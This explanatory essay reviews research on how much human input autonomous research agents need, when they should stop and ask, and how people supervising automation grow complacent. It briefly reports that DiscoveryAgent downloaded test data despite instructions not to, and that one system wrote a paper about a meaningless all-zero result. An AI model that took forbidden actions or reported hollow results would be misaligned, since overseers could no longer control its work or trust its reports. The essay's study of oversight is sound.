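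Extra computing may provide some of the benefit of human input. When Liu and colleagues ran the unattended system three times per topic and kept the best paper, average quality was 5.62, higher than in any mode with human input except CoPilot. The increase is partly due to selecting papers by the same score that measures success, and only three of the ten papers counted as accepted. But a run costs between $3 and $15 in model fees, so two more attempts may well be cheaper than an hour of an expert's time.

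Human input clearly helped when the system had to compare ways of estimating a model's accuracy from a small dataset. In Full-Auto mode, the system planned eight methods, and the experiment recorded an estimation error of exactly zero for all eight. The system still wrote a paper about this result. The numbers passed its check for invented data because the experiment had produced them. In CoPilot mode, the human input included an instruction to make sure the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a meaningful comparison.

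A competent researcher would have stopped at eight identical zeros, but a simple rule might have been enough to stop the run. The system's software had detected that the conditions were identical and issued a warning, but it let the run continue. Teams could reserve human attention for problems they can't yet describe in a rule, and turn each problem they find into an automatic check for later runs.

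### Five minutes of redirection

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* more directly compares an unattended loop with a brief human intervention. Prolific sells researchers access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judgement is valuable.

Its team used the autoresearch loop to improve a small language model by training it on pairs of answers from which another AI model, GPT-4, had picked the one it preferred. The score was the share of pairs held back from training on which the trained model agreed with GPT-4. An untrained model scores 0.5 by definition.

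Claude Opus 4.7 ran 50 experiments over about eight hours, and five of the experiments failed because of software errors. It ended with a score of 0.492, slightly worse than no training. One experiment had reached 0.508, but the agent couldn't reproduce the result. Early in the run, the agent noted that it should try other kinds of changes, including LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, but it tried none of them in the next 40 experiments.

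A researcher then opened a new session with the same model, gave it the results, and asked it to review them and propose something the loop had not tried. Claude suggested using LoRA with a smaller training set of only those pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The score rose to 0.628, and a larger add-on raised it to 0.648. The researcher's guidance took about five minutes.

Prolific then asked 305 people to compare answers from the different models without knowing which model had written them. They made 1,507 judgements in total:

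| Training method | Automatic score | How often people preferred it to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% |
| Loop's final settings | 0.492 | 52.1% |
| LoRA with selected data | 0.628 | 66.4% |
| LoRA with selected data and a larger add-on | 0.648 | 59.7% |

Only the two LoRA results differed from an even split by a statistically significant margin. The redirection therefore produced models that people preferred, as well as a better score.

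The researcher contributed by noticing that the loop was stuck and asking for something different. This required no special knowledge of the problem, and Prolific accepts that anyone with experience of running agents could have written the prompt. A timer might have worked just as well, and Prolific suggests testing a loop that automatically reviews its approach every few experiments, but it did not run one. Starting a new session may also have helped. With a single run of each kind, the study can't separate that effect from the effect of the human's request or from luck.

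Safdar and Saadeldin also had to redirect their agent, which looked for structural ideas only after they told it that its progress had stalled. The agents in the shadow evaluations received repeated rejections but were never told to abandon their plan, so they might also have benefited from a blunt request to start again. However, Prolific's loop had a score to show whether the new idea worked. On an open question, someone would still have to judge whether the new direction was better than the old one.

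Prolific also argues that people are needed to choose between the best models, but its evidence is thin. Its participants ranked the smaller add-on first overall, while the automatic score favoured the larger one. When people compared the two directly, however, they chose the larger add-on 52.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The automatic score and the human ranking otherwise put the four trained models in the same order, and the score alone would have shown that both LoRA models were far better than anything the loop had found. Human raters are more likely to be worth their cost when a score improves and nobody knows whether users will notice.

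### When human input makes things worse

People can also overrule a system that was right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did not outperform whichever of the two did better alone. The combinations tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. This pattern led Tang and colleagues to try letting the AI coordinate the work.

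Overruling an automated system can make its results less accurate. Suppose a fraud detector classifies 100 payments and gets 80 right. A data scientist overrules 20 of its decisions, of which eight were wrong and 12 were right. This fixes eight mistakes but creates 12 new ones, so the number of correct answers falls to 76. The data scientist improves the result only if more than half of the overruled decisions were wrong.

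Someone who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve its results by overruling it only where they know something it doesn't. For example, a data scientist who knows that one branch labelled its frauds badly should probably overrule the fraud detector on payments from that branch and leave the rest alone. Many people presumably find it hard to tell when they should overrule the system.

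The average may also underestimate what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis, found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Results were somewhat better in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out, but the evidence for this difference is tentative. The studies also differed in other ways, so feedback may not have caused the improvement.

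These experiments predate research agents that can work for days. Their main lesson still seems to apply, because a person who overrules an agent's choice of learning rate faces the same problem as one who overrules a fraud detector.

### How the answer changes as models improve

If people help mainly where they are better than the AI, fewer decisions should be worth giving them as models improve. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents now complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though the company says humans are still central to AI development. In many projects, choosing settings and writing experiment code are already poor uses of an expert's time.

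Study design may be the next research decision to need less human judgement. Hall and Myers compared recent models in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention a more optimistic analysis, which found that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of a human expert. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing the next experiment within a project is a narrower skill than choosing a question worth months of work, and models could have overtaken experts at the narrower skill first.

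*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an even larger experiment, in which 936 agents shared a server for papers and a chat workspace for 12 weeks. People from 35 laboratories chose the topics, budgets and hardware, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. These agents also produced few new ideas, but they reliably found mistakes when they ran the code. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own errors before publishing. Checking results may therefore be easier to hand over than deciding what to study, if the results come from code that another agent can run.

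Companies will have a strong incentive to hand over the remaining decisions too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even a hundredfold increase in the speed of some steps does little for a project held up by the others. If people's decisions take up a share *s* of the project's time and agents do everything else *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If human decisions take a fifth of a project's time and everything else becomes 100 times faster, the project runs only about 4.8 times faster. Nearly all the remaining time is then spent waiting for people. Their decisions may be the main reason the research is good, but a manager could easily conclude from the delay that the people are the problem.

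Teams can use their own experiments, not just general studies, to decide which choices to leave to the agent. When an experiment is quick and has a clear score, they can run both the human's choice and the agent's whenever the two disagree. In autoresearch, this would take five extra minutes per disagreement. If the human's choice of learning rate won only 12 of 40 such comparisons, there would be little reason to keep asking for it. The method won't work for choosing a research question, because each option takes months and people may disagree about which result was better.

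People should keep making the decisions that someone has to answer for, such as how many honest customers a bank may block to stop one fraud, even if a model would predict more accurately. An agent could estimate the consequences of each limit better than the data scientist, which would be a good reason to get its estimates before setting the limit.

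## When the system should stop and ask

People can reserve certain decisions for themselves, but during an overnight run only the agent is there to notice when one comes up. It can make the decision, ask its user, or leave it undecided. Asking about everything saves the user little work, but an agent that never asks may work on the wrong problem all night.

Every mixed-initiative system must choose whether to act or ask, because either the person or the system may start an action or a conversation. Horvitz proposed in 1999 that the system should pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

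### Acting, asking and doing nothing

LookOut, Horvitz's meeting-scheduling program, read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high.

A research agent could use the same method when it considers a long training run that nobody has explicitly requested. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the run. Suppose that launching it is worth 100 points if the user wants it and −400 if they don't, because an unwanted run uses up computing time they needed for something else. Asking first is worth 80 if they want the run and −20 if they don't, since the question costs 20 points in either case. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected utilities are:

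launch: 100*p* − 400(1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 400

ask: 80*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 20

do nothing: 0

Asking beats doing nothing when 100*p* − 20 is above 0, which means *p* is above 0.2. Launching beats asking when 500*p* − 400 is above 100*p* − 20, which means *p* is above 0.95. The agent should ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.95. At 0.9, for example, launching is worth 50 points on average and asking is worth 70. An agent with no way to ask should launch when *p* is above 0.8.

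The upper limit is high because an unwanted run costs 20 times as much as a question. When the user wants the run, asking and launching lead to the same result except for the cost of the question. Asking is therefore better than launching when:

(1 − *p*) × loss from an unwanted run > cost of asking

If the penalty for an unwanted run were 40 points, the agent could launch a run without asking whenever the probability that the user wanted it was above 0.5. If the penalty were 4,000 points, that probability would have to be above 0.995.

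The range also narrows as questions become more expensive:

| Cost of a question | When the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| 5 | *p* between 0.05 and 0.99 |
| 20 | *p* between 0.20 and 0.95 |
| 40 | *p* between 0.40 and 0.90 |
| 60 | *p* between 0.60 and 0.85 |
| 80 | Never; it should launch above 0.80 and otherwise do nothing |

The lower limit moves four times as fast as the upper one. With these values, an agent whose user is busy should respond mainly by dropping its less likely ideas, and should launch only slightly more runs without permission.

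According to *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, a question interrupts the person, holds up the work until they reply, and can reduce their trust in the agent if it asks too often. The delay was a minor problem for LookOut, whose user was already at the screen, but a research agent that asks something at 2 a.m. may not get an answer until 9 a.m. The agent can lose less time by continuing with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

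LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. A research agent could start with a ten-minute trial on a small part of the data, which would waste less if nobody wanted the full run. Few users could put a number on every outcome, so Horvitz also let them set the two probability thresholds directly, which would probably suit users of research agents too.

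### Badly calibrated confidence

The rule depends on the agent's probabilities being well calibrated. The user should want about 90% of the runs that the agent rates as 90% likely to be wanted. Suppose an agent sets *p* at 0.97 for each of 100 runs, but the user wants only 80 of them. The agent launches all 100 without asking. The 80 wanted runs gain 8,000 points and the 20 unwanted ones lose 8,000, for a net gain of zero. Asking every time would have gained 6,000.

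Too little confidence does less damage in this example. If the agent sets *p* at 0.8 when the user wants 99 of the 100 runs, it asks every time and gains 7,900 points, compared with 9,500 for launching all 100 without asking.

A team could check calibration by recording the agent's estimates beside its users' answers. The team would also have to ask users about some of the runs the agent launched without permission, since those include its confident mistakes.

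Agents tested in early 2026 often failed to notice that they needed to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps created by removing essential information, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. One task required a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could question a simulated human, but this helped only if they asked about a real gap.

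Claude Opus 4.6 did best of four models on the database tasks. Given three attempts at each task, it solved 90.7% with full information but 39.3% when it had to ask for missing information. It asked about 61.2% of the gaps, and 54.3% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14.0% of the gaps and solved 5.3% of the tasks. On the programming tasks, every model asked about fewer than half of the gaps.

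The drop would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing. The failures still show a limit of Horvitz's rule. The GPT models tended to start writing code without identifying the gaps, and an agent that hasn't identified a gap won't calculate whether to ask about it.

### How long an answer stays useful

Agents often can't identify what is missing until they have begun, so asking questions at the start won't prevent every later interruption. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

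Waiting to ask is also risky, because the agent may build on a wrong assumption in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of delay with 84 tasks that each lacked one piece of information. They supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the agent would normally need. The agents could not ask for it, so the results do not depend on whether they noticed it was missing.

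On a set of fairly short tasks with outside tools, the proportion that agents solved in at least one of three attempts was:

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

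An early answer about the goal helped almost as much as a complete request, but most of that benefit was gone 30% of the way through the task. Gulati and colleagues argue that answers about data remain useful until about halfway. This seems optimistic, since the benefit on these tasks fell from 13 percentage points to three by the 30% mark. The groups were also small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

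Agents still benefited from receiving a missing rule late. On code-repair tasks, they solved 56% without the rule, 81% when they received it after 10% of the work, and 68% when they received it after 90%. This contradicts Gulati and colleagues' broader conclusion that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. A rule that arrives late may require only a small correction to finished code, whereas a goal that arrives late can make all the work useless.

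In a separate test, the agents could ask a simulated user who had the right answer. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The two that asked did so far too late to settle a goal, though newer models may do better. In an eight-hour research run, the 10% mark comes after 48 minutes. A short check at about that time, after the agent has looked at the data but before it starts long training runs, could catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix.

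### Four channels for human feedback

A well-timed answer also needs a way into the system. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, reviewed research agents for science and sorted them by the main channel through which people give feedback. For an agent that investigates a fraud detector's weekend errors, the channels might work like this:

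| Channel | What the data scientist can do |
|---|---|
| On finished work | Read the final report and reject its conclusion |
| Between phases | Approve the hypotheses before the agent designs experiments, then check the results before it writes them up |
| On plans | Correct the list of planned analyses before the agent starts them |
| At any time | Interrupt an analysis when the agent uses the wrong month's payments |

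Feedback on finished work was the most common channel, but it comes after the system has used its budget. Only a few systems let people step in at any time. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that feedback on plans is especially valuable when the goal is unclear. Reviewing a plan won't reveal a problem that appears only in the data, however, so a user would often want more than one channel.

People have the most control when they can interrupt the system at any time, provided they know when to do so. Emami and colleagues point out that either a person has to keep watching or the agent has to know when to ask for help. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes an agent whose user can pause it, edit its to-do list or code, and let it continue. Yang and Weng ran all their tests without human intervention, so their good results show that these controls need not weaken an agent working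 alone, but not how much the controls help.

The agent also has to respond well when a user interrupts it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on long web tasks in which users added to, revised or withdrew their requests partway through, and found that even strong models had difficulty. A research agent faces a similar problem when a user changes the dataset halfway through. It must follow the new instruction and decide which earlier results are still valid.

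### SmartPause: learning where to stop

SmartPause is part of AutoResearchClaw, the 23-stage system whose CoPilot mode did best in the comparison of seven amounts of human input. Liu and colleagues designed SmartPause to estimate the system's uncertainty at each stage and, if it is above a threshold, to pause and present the decision to the researcher. It then records the response and adjusts the threshold, so that the system pauses more at stages where the researcher often overrides it and continues alone at stages where they nearly always approve.

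AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide* adds that whether SmartPause stops the work also depends on the quality of the work and the importance of the stage. For example, it pauses more readily at the choice of hypotheses than at routine steps. During a pause, the researcher can approve the work, reject it, edit it, discuss it with the AI or give instructions for later stages.

This resembles Horvitz's rule, with past decisions helping to estimate what the researcher wants. If a researcher has rejected six of the last 20 experiment designs, 0.7 is a reasonable first guess at the chance that they will approve the next one. But the system needs a lot of experience for this. According to the guide, it adapts to a researcher's habits after five or more runs, but a researcher who would override a certain stage one time in five would still approve it five times in a row about a third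 of the time.

After SmartPause stops asking about a stage, it gets little new evidence that it should start again. Its record may also be misleading if the researcher approved requests out of habit. Occasional random pauses at stages that normally run alone would help with the first problem by showing whether the researcher still agrees.

The delay can also be long. By default, AutoResearchClaw waits up to 24 hours for a reply. In one example from the guide, a researcher starts a run at 6 p.m. and goes home. The system pauses at 6:42 p.m. to ask about its hypotheses and is still waiting the next morning, although a whole run normally takes only two to four hours plus the researcher's time. Users can instead let the system continue if no one replies in time, which moves it from level 5 to level 6 on the old scale of automation.

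Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately or with live researchers, so nobody yet knows whether it learns to stop in the right places.

### A gatekeeper at ambiguities and forks

Another design gives the decision to a separate agent. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes Deep Research, a system built mainly for biology. In each cycle, it plans tasks, searches the literature and analyses data, then updates its hypothesis and a running summary of its findings. In semi-autonomous mode, a gatekeeper agent then decides whether to start another cycle or return control to the researcher.

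The gatekeeper pauses for any of seven reasons:

- The findings contradict each other in a way that affects the main hypothesis.
- The researcher's question has more than one possible meaning, or the work may be heading somewhere they don't want.
- The possible next steps lead in incompatible directions.
- The same evidence supports competing conclusions.
- The next step is a complex analysis that the researcher did not request, such as training a model.
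- The hypothesis is well supported and further work would add little.
- The system has already answered the question well enough.

The researcher can then approve the next plan, remove tasks, add data or change the objective. By default, the system runs at most five cycles in this mode.

For the fraud detector, the gatekeeper might stop when the weekend errors could come from either careless labelling or a real change in customers' behaviour. Checking the labels would address the first, and collecting new data would address the second. If the budget covers only one, the data scientist should probably choose.

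Unlike SmartPause, the gatekeeper needs no record of earlier runs, and its reasons for stopping are easy to understand. But it has to recognise a contradiction or an ambiguous request, and the agents in Trinh and colleagues' tests often missed such problems. The gatekeeper also decides only at the end of a cycle, after the system has done the planned work. Weidener and colleagues tested the agent that analyses data but not the gatekeeper, so they don't show how often it stops too early or too late.

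### Returning control between hypotheses

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach and lets the scientist choose each new hypothesis. Between rounds of research, one agent reads a summary of the findings so far and proposes several hypotheses. The scientist selects one, edits it, asks for others or writes their own. A director agent then tests the hypothesis without further approval, using other agents to search the literature, write code and analyse data. Its results go into the summary, and control returns to the scientist.

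Before choosing, the scientist can question an audit agent that has access to the complete record, including saved versions of the code. The agent can explain why the system ran an analysis, find the evidence for a claim or reproduce a result. In one experiment, eight people had an hour to find errors that Queen and colleagues had inserted into an AI-written paper. The four who had the audit agent found 3.5 errors on average, while the four who had only the paper and its code found 0.25. The groups were tiny, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people can make better use of a pause if they can ask an agent about the record.

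The evidence on steering is weaker. Queen and colleagues compared an autonomous run with one steered by a machine-learning scientist, where the task was to predict how mutations affect proteins. Across 217 datasets, the median correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.551 with steering and 0.531 without, and the steered model did better on 134 datasets. The difference between the two models is statistically significant, but it comes from one expert and one run of each kind. A second autonomous run might have chosen a better approach by luck.

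With fixed stops, the agent doesn't have to judge when to stop, but they don't help when something goes wrong between them. In an earlier version of the autonomous run, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data despite instructions not to. The audit agent helped the researchers trace the download to a particular round. They went back to the last good version, blocked such downloads and reran the later rounds. A scientist who only chose hypotheses could easily have missed the download.

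Even a long project can need few stops. An astronomer who used DiscoveryAgent to estimate the distances of galaxies steered it through 16 rounds, in which it trained 190 versions of a model. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports 16 human interventions, in a project on copper–zinc alloys that took about two weeks. The agents used software tools 13,679 times, or about 855 times per intervention. Nine interventions were approvals at forks in the research or responses to problems the system had escalated. Four were technical corrections, which became reusable instructions for the agents, and those faults did not recur.

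Two or three decisions every few days would be manageable for most researchers. But Fei and colleagues studied a single run without a comparison, so we can't tell whether some of the 16 interventions were unnecessary or whether a few more would have improved the work.

### What happened when an agent asked more

Emami and colleagues tested how often an agent asks questions when nothing forces it to stop. They gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini ten tasks, each running from a research idea to a finished report. In the first condition, the agent had no tool for asking questions. In the second, it had the tool, a description of the kinds of feedback people can give, and encouragement to seek feedback. In the third, it also had instructions to ask before every action.

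The agent asked no questions in the first condition, one in the second and 92 in the third. Its average scores were 0.39, 0.36 and 0.24. So encouragement had almost no effect on its behaviour. When the agent lacked something important, it tended to make an assumption and continue.

Every question received an automatic prompt to continue instead of a human answer, so these scores don't show that human help makes research worse. The test measures when the agent asks and how interruptions affect its results, not how much a helpful answer would improve them. The score fell by more than a third between the first and third conditions, so the interruptions may do considerable harm, although the instruction to ask constantly could also have changed how the agent approached the tasks. The small drop in the second condition probably means little, because the agent asked only one question in ten tasks.

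In the third condition, 71% of the questions were requests to assess the agent's work, 25% were requests for guidance and only 4% were invitations to correct it. Few people would want to answer nine questions per task when most are about whether the work looks all right. Real answers to well-chosen questions can be far more valuable. In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, telling agents the missing goal early nearly doubled the share of tasks they solved.

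### Training agents to ask at the right time

The failure of simple encouragement suggests that agents may need training to ask well. Rewarding them only for finding gaps would teach them to ask about everything, so Trinh and colleagues built the reward around Ask-F1, a version of the F1 score in which recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant:

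Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1, which combines the two, is 14.5%. A fairly small model trained with a reward based on Ask-F1 learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either programming or database tasks also improved its results on the other kind, so it seems to have learned something general about recognising what it couldn't find out alone.

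Training can also teach an agent to stop asking questions too soon. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares methods for conversations in which an assistant must work out which object the user means. With one method, the assistant asked questions in every ambiguous conversation and in none of the clear ones, and it stopped after the right number 98% of the time. One training run of another method produced a model that asked only one question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three. A third system was no more accurate than one that never asked, because most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the shopping cart.

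Agents can also ask better questions without any training. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that looks for choices the user has left open, then uses semantic checks and evidence from running code to find the ones that matter. The method also uses earlier answers to avoid unnecessary questions. In tests, all four coding agents chose their questions better with it. An AutoML system could do something similar by running a short search under each reading of an unclear request, and it would not need to ask if all the searches led to the same model.

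A limit on questions is an even simpler remedy. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026) allowed agents in customer-service tasks only one to three questions. This reduced the estimated burden on users by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13% with little loss. A user of autoresearch could set a similar limit of three questions per night, but the agent might use them all before midnight, so it would be safer to exempt questions about decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

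This kind of training is easier with customer service and coding benchmarks, because their designers know what information is missing and can score each question immediately. In open-ended research, the user may not know the answer either, and it can take weeks of experiments to find out whether a question was worth asking. Records of real projects that include every question, answer and later change of direction would be closer to the training data developers need.

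## How people adapt to automated systems

Someone who uses the same system for months learns how to phrase requests, which mistakes to look for and when to leave it alone. They may also stop reading its messages and forget how to do the work themselves. Both changes affect how well they can direct a research agent. Researchers first described the harmful changes among factory workers and pilots.

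### Four problems from control rooms and cockpits

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, so the operator ends up watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Handling a failure usually requires actions that aren't routine. The operator therefore needs more skill than before, but has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand.

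In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz want the user to be the pilot and AI the co-pilot. They draw on Bainbridge and on aviation to warn of failing vigilance, difficult takeovers, loss of skill and automation bias.

People's attention fades when little happens. In a 1950 study, even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events on a display for more than about half an hour. Some plants make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm works better, although somebody still has to notice if it breaks.

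Taking over from an automated system is difficult because the operator has to know both how the process works and what it is doing at that moment. Bainbridge described operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. In 1985, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on a Boeing 747's autopilot during an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet. A research agent could similarly hide a fault if it shrank the batch size every time a graphics processor ran out of memory. The run wouldn't crash, and its user might learn of the problem only from disappointing results.

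Skills fade without use. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied 16 airline pilots as they flew with more and more of the automation switched off. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

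In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Their accuracy differed significantly between four groups with different levels of practice and training. The groups also differed in rank and in whether they flew long or short routes, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

If data scientists are like the pilots Casner studied, one who supervises agents for a year will still be able to write a training script, but may be worse at keeping track of which results support the current hypothesis and which ideas the agent has already ruled out. A person needs to know both to redirect an agent that is stuck.

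Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of alerts, without enough checking. After airlines introduced autopilots, accident analyses found that some pilots had accepted whatever the system did or had acted only when it alerted them. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, trace this complacency to the long period when highly reliable automation works properly before it first fails. Sellen and Horvitz also mention deference between people. At Tenerife airport in 1977, junior crew members' reluctance to challenge their captain contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history.

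### Why commanders may be more exposed

A commander is probably more exposed to these problems than someone who takes part in the work. A person who helps to choose every tenth experiment has to read recent results, so they know the state of the project when something goes wrong, and they practise judging experiments as they go. A commander who returns after 100 experiments has to work out the state of the project from the log. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and Wickens supports this concern. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

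Taking part in the work helps people notice faults only in the part they do. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the measurements they use for control, but may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes in other measurements. A human co-pilot who helps choose experiments could still miss a fault in how the agent cleans the data.

The comparison with aviation also exaggerates some of the danger, because users can pause most training runs while they catch up, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, as it is for most experiments. The half-hour limit on attention also matters less, because a commander who reads the log in the morning doesn't have to watch a screen all night.

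It is harder to ensure that people judge the results well. Bainbridge pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, its staff can't check each decision and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. A data scientist can't confirm that Bayesian optimisation picked the right configuration for its 37th trial, but can check whether the finished fraud detector's mistakes are sensible. This check still requires knowledge of fraud and of models, which the data scientist may be using less and less.

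### Learning a tool's limits

Experience also makes people better at using a system. In *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who had used AutoML at work, in fields including healthcare, finance and music streaming. The 2022 interviews showed that these users knew the tools' weaknesses well and had developed ways around them.

One interviewee used a commercial AutoML service to recognise speech in an app for tracking daily habits. The service often turned "7 to 9" into "729". The interviewee couldn't change the model, so they asked users to say "7 to 9 AM" or "7 to 9 in the morning", which gave the system enough context to get the times right.

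Another interviewee, who worked on credit scores, didn't trust a new AutoML model on its reported accuracy alone. Their company ran the existing model and the new one on the same task and compared the scores. It was inclined to accept the new model if the results were close, and suspected a problem if they were far apart.

Some users plotted learning curves by hand to check whether training had gone sensibly, or compared several runs with different settings. A Kenyan health organisation had begun to build its own AutoML system, partly because it needed better support for Swahili. Many interviewees also learned when not to use AutoML.

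These workarounds show skill, but they have drawbacks. In the first case, the people using the app had to change how they spoke to suit the software. Comparing a new model with an old one catches gross errors with little effort, but it can also penalise the new model for correcting the old one's mistakes, and it can't reveal mistakes that both make. A workaround may also become useless or harmful when the developer changes the system.

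The sample leaves out people who tried AutoML and gave it up, since everyone in it had used the technology at work. More than half of the interviewees were recruited by word of mouth. The study describes how resourceful users cope, but it can't be used to estimate how many users become resourceful.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at experience on a much larger scale. It covered Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

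Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic thinks that users supervise differently as they gain experience: newer users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in automatic approval could also come from growing complacency, in which people stop checking because the agent has usually been right. Complacency alone wouldn't explain why experienced users interrupt more often, so the figures somewhat favour Anthropic's explanation, though several others are possible.

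Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users may also approve each action only because the product is set up that way by default. The two groups may also have differed from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more comfortable with automation in their first week than other people ever become.

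Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason, and in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Total corrections could fall while interruptions rise, because someone who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing permission. Suppose each turn contains two requests and a new user refuses 3% of them. They would refuse at least one request in about 6% of turns and interrupt another 5%, so they would correct the agent in up to 11% of turns. A user who has switched to automatic approval and interrupts 9% of turns would correct it less often overall.

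Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures suggest that any careless supervision did little harm, but better models could explain both changes.

Interruption rates alone don't show how many faults users catch. Suppose 50 of 1,000 turns contain a serious fault, and new users interrupt 50 turns while experienced users interrupt 90. If new users catch 15 of the faults and experienced users catch 40, experience has made supervision much better. If both groups catch 15, the extra interruptions have not improved safety.

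To tell whether users are becoming complacent or targeting their supervision better, researchers would have to follow the same users over time, compare tasks of similar difficulty, and identify which turns contained a fault. They could then measure the share of faults users stopped, how quickly they stopped them, and how many faults turned up later in finished code. If users were becoming complacent, they would catch a smaller share of faults as they gained experience. If they were targeting their supervision better, that share would hold steady or rise, and more of their interruptions would fall on faulty turns.

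### Permission requests that nobody reads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's individual permission requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), gives 97%. Neither post explains how the company counted, so the increase might reflect more careless users, safer requests or a different method.

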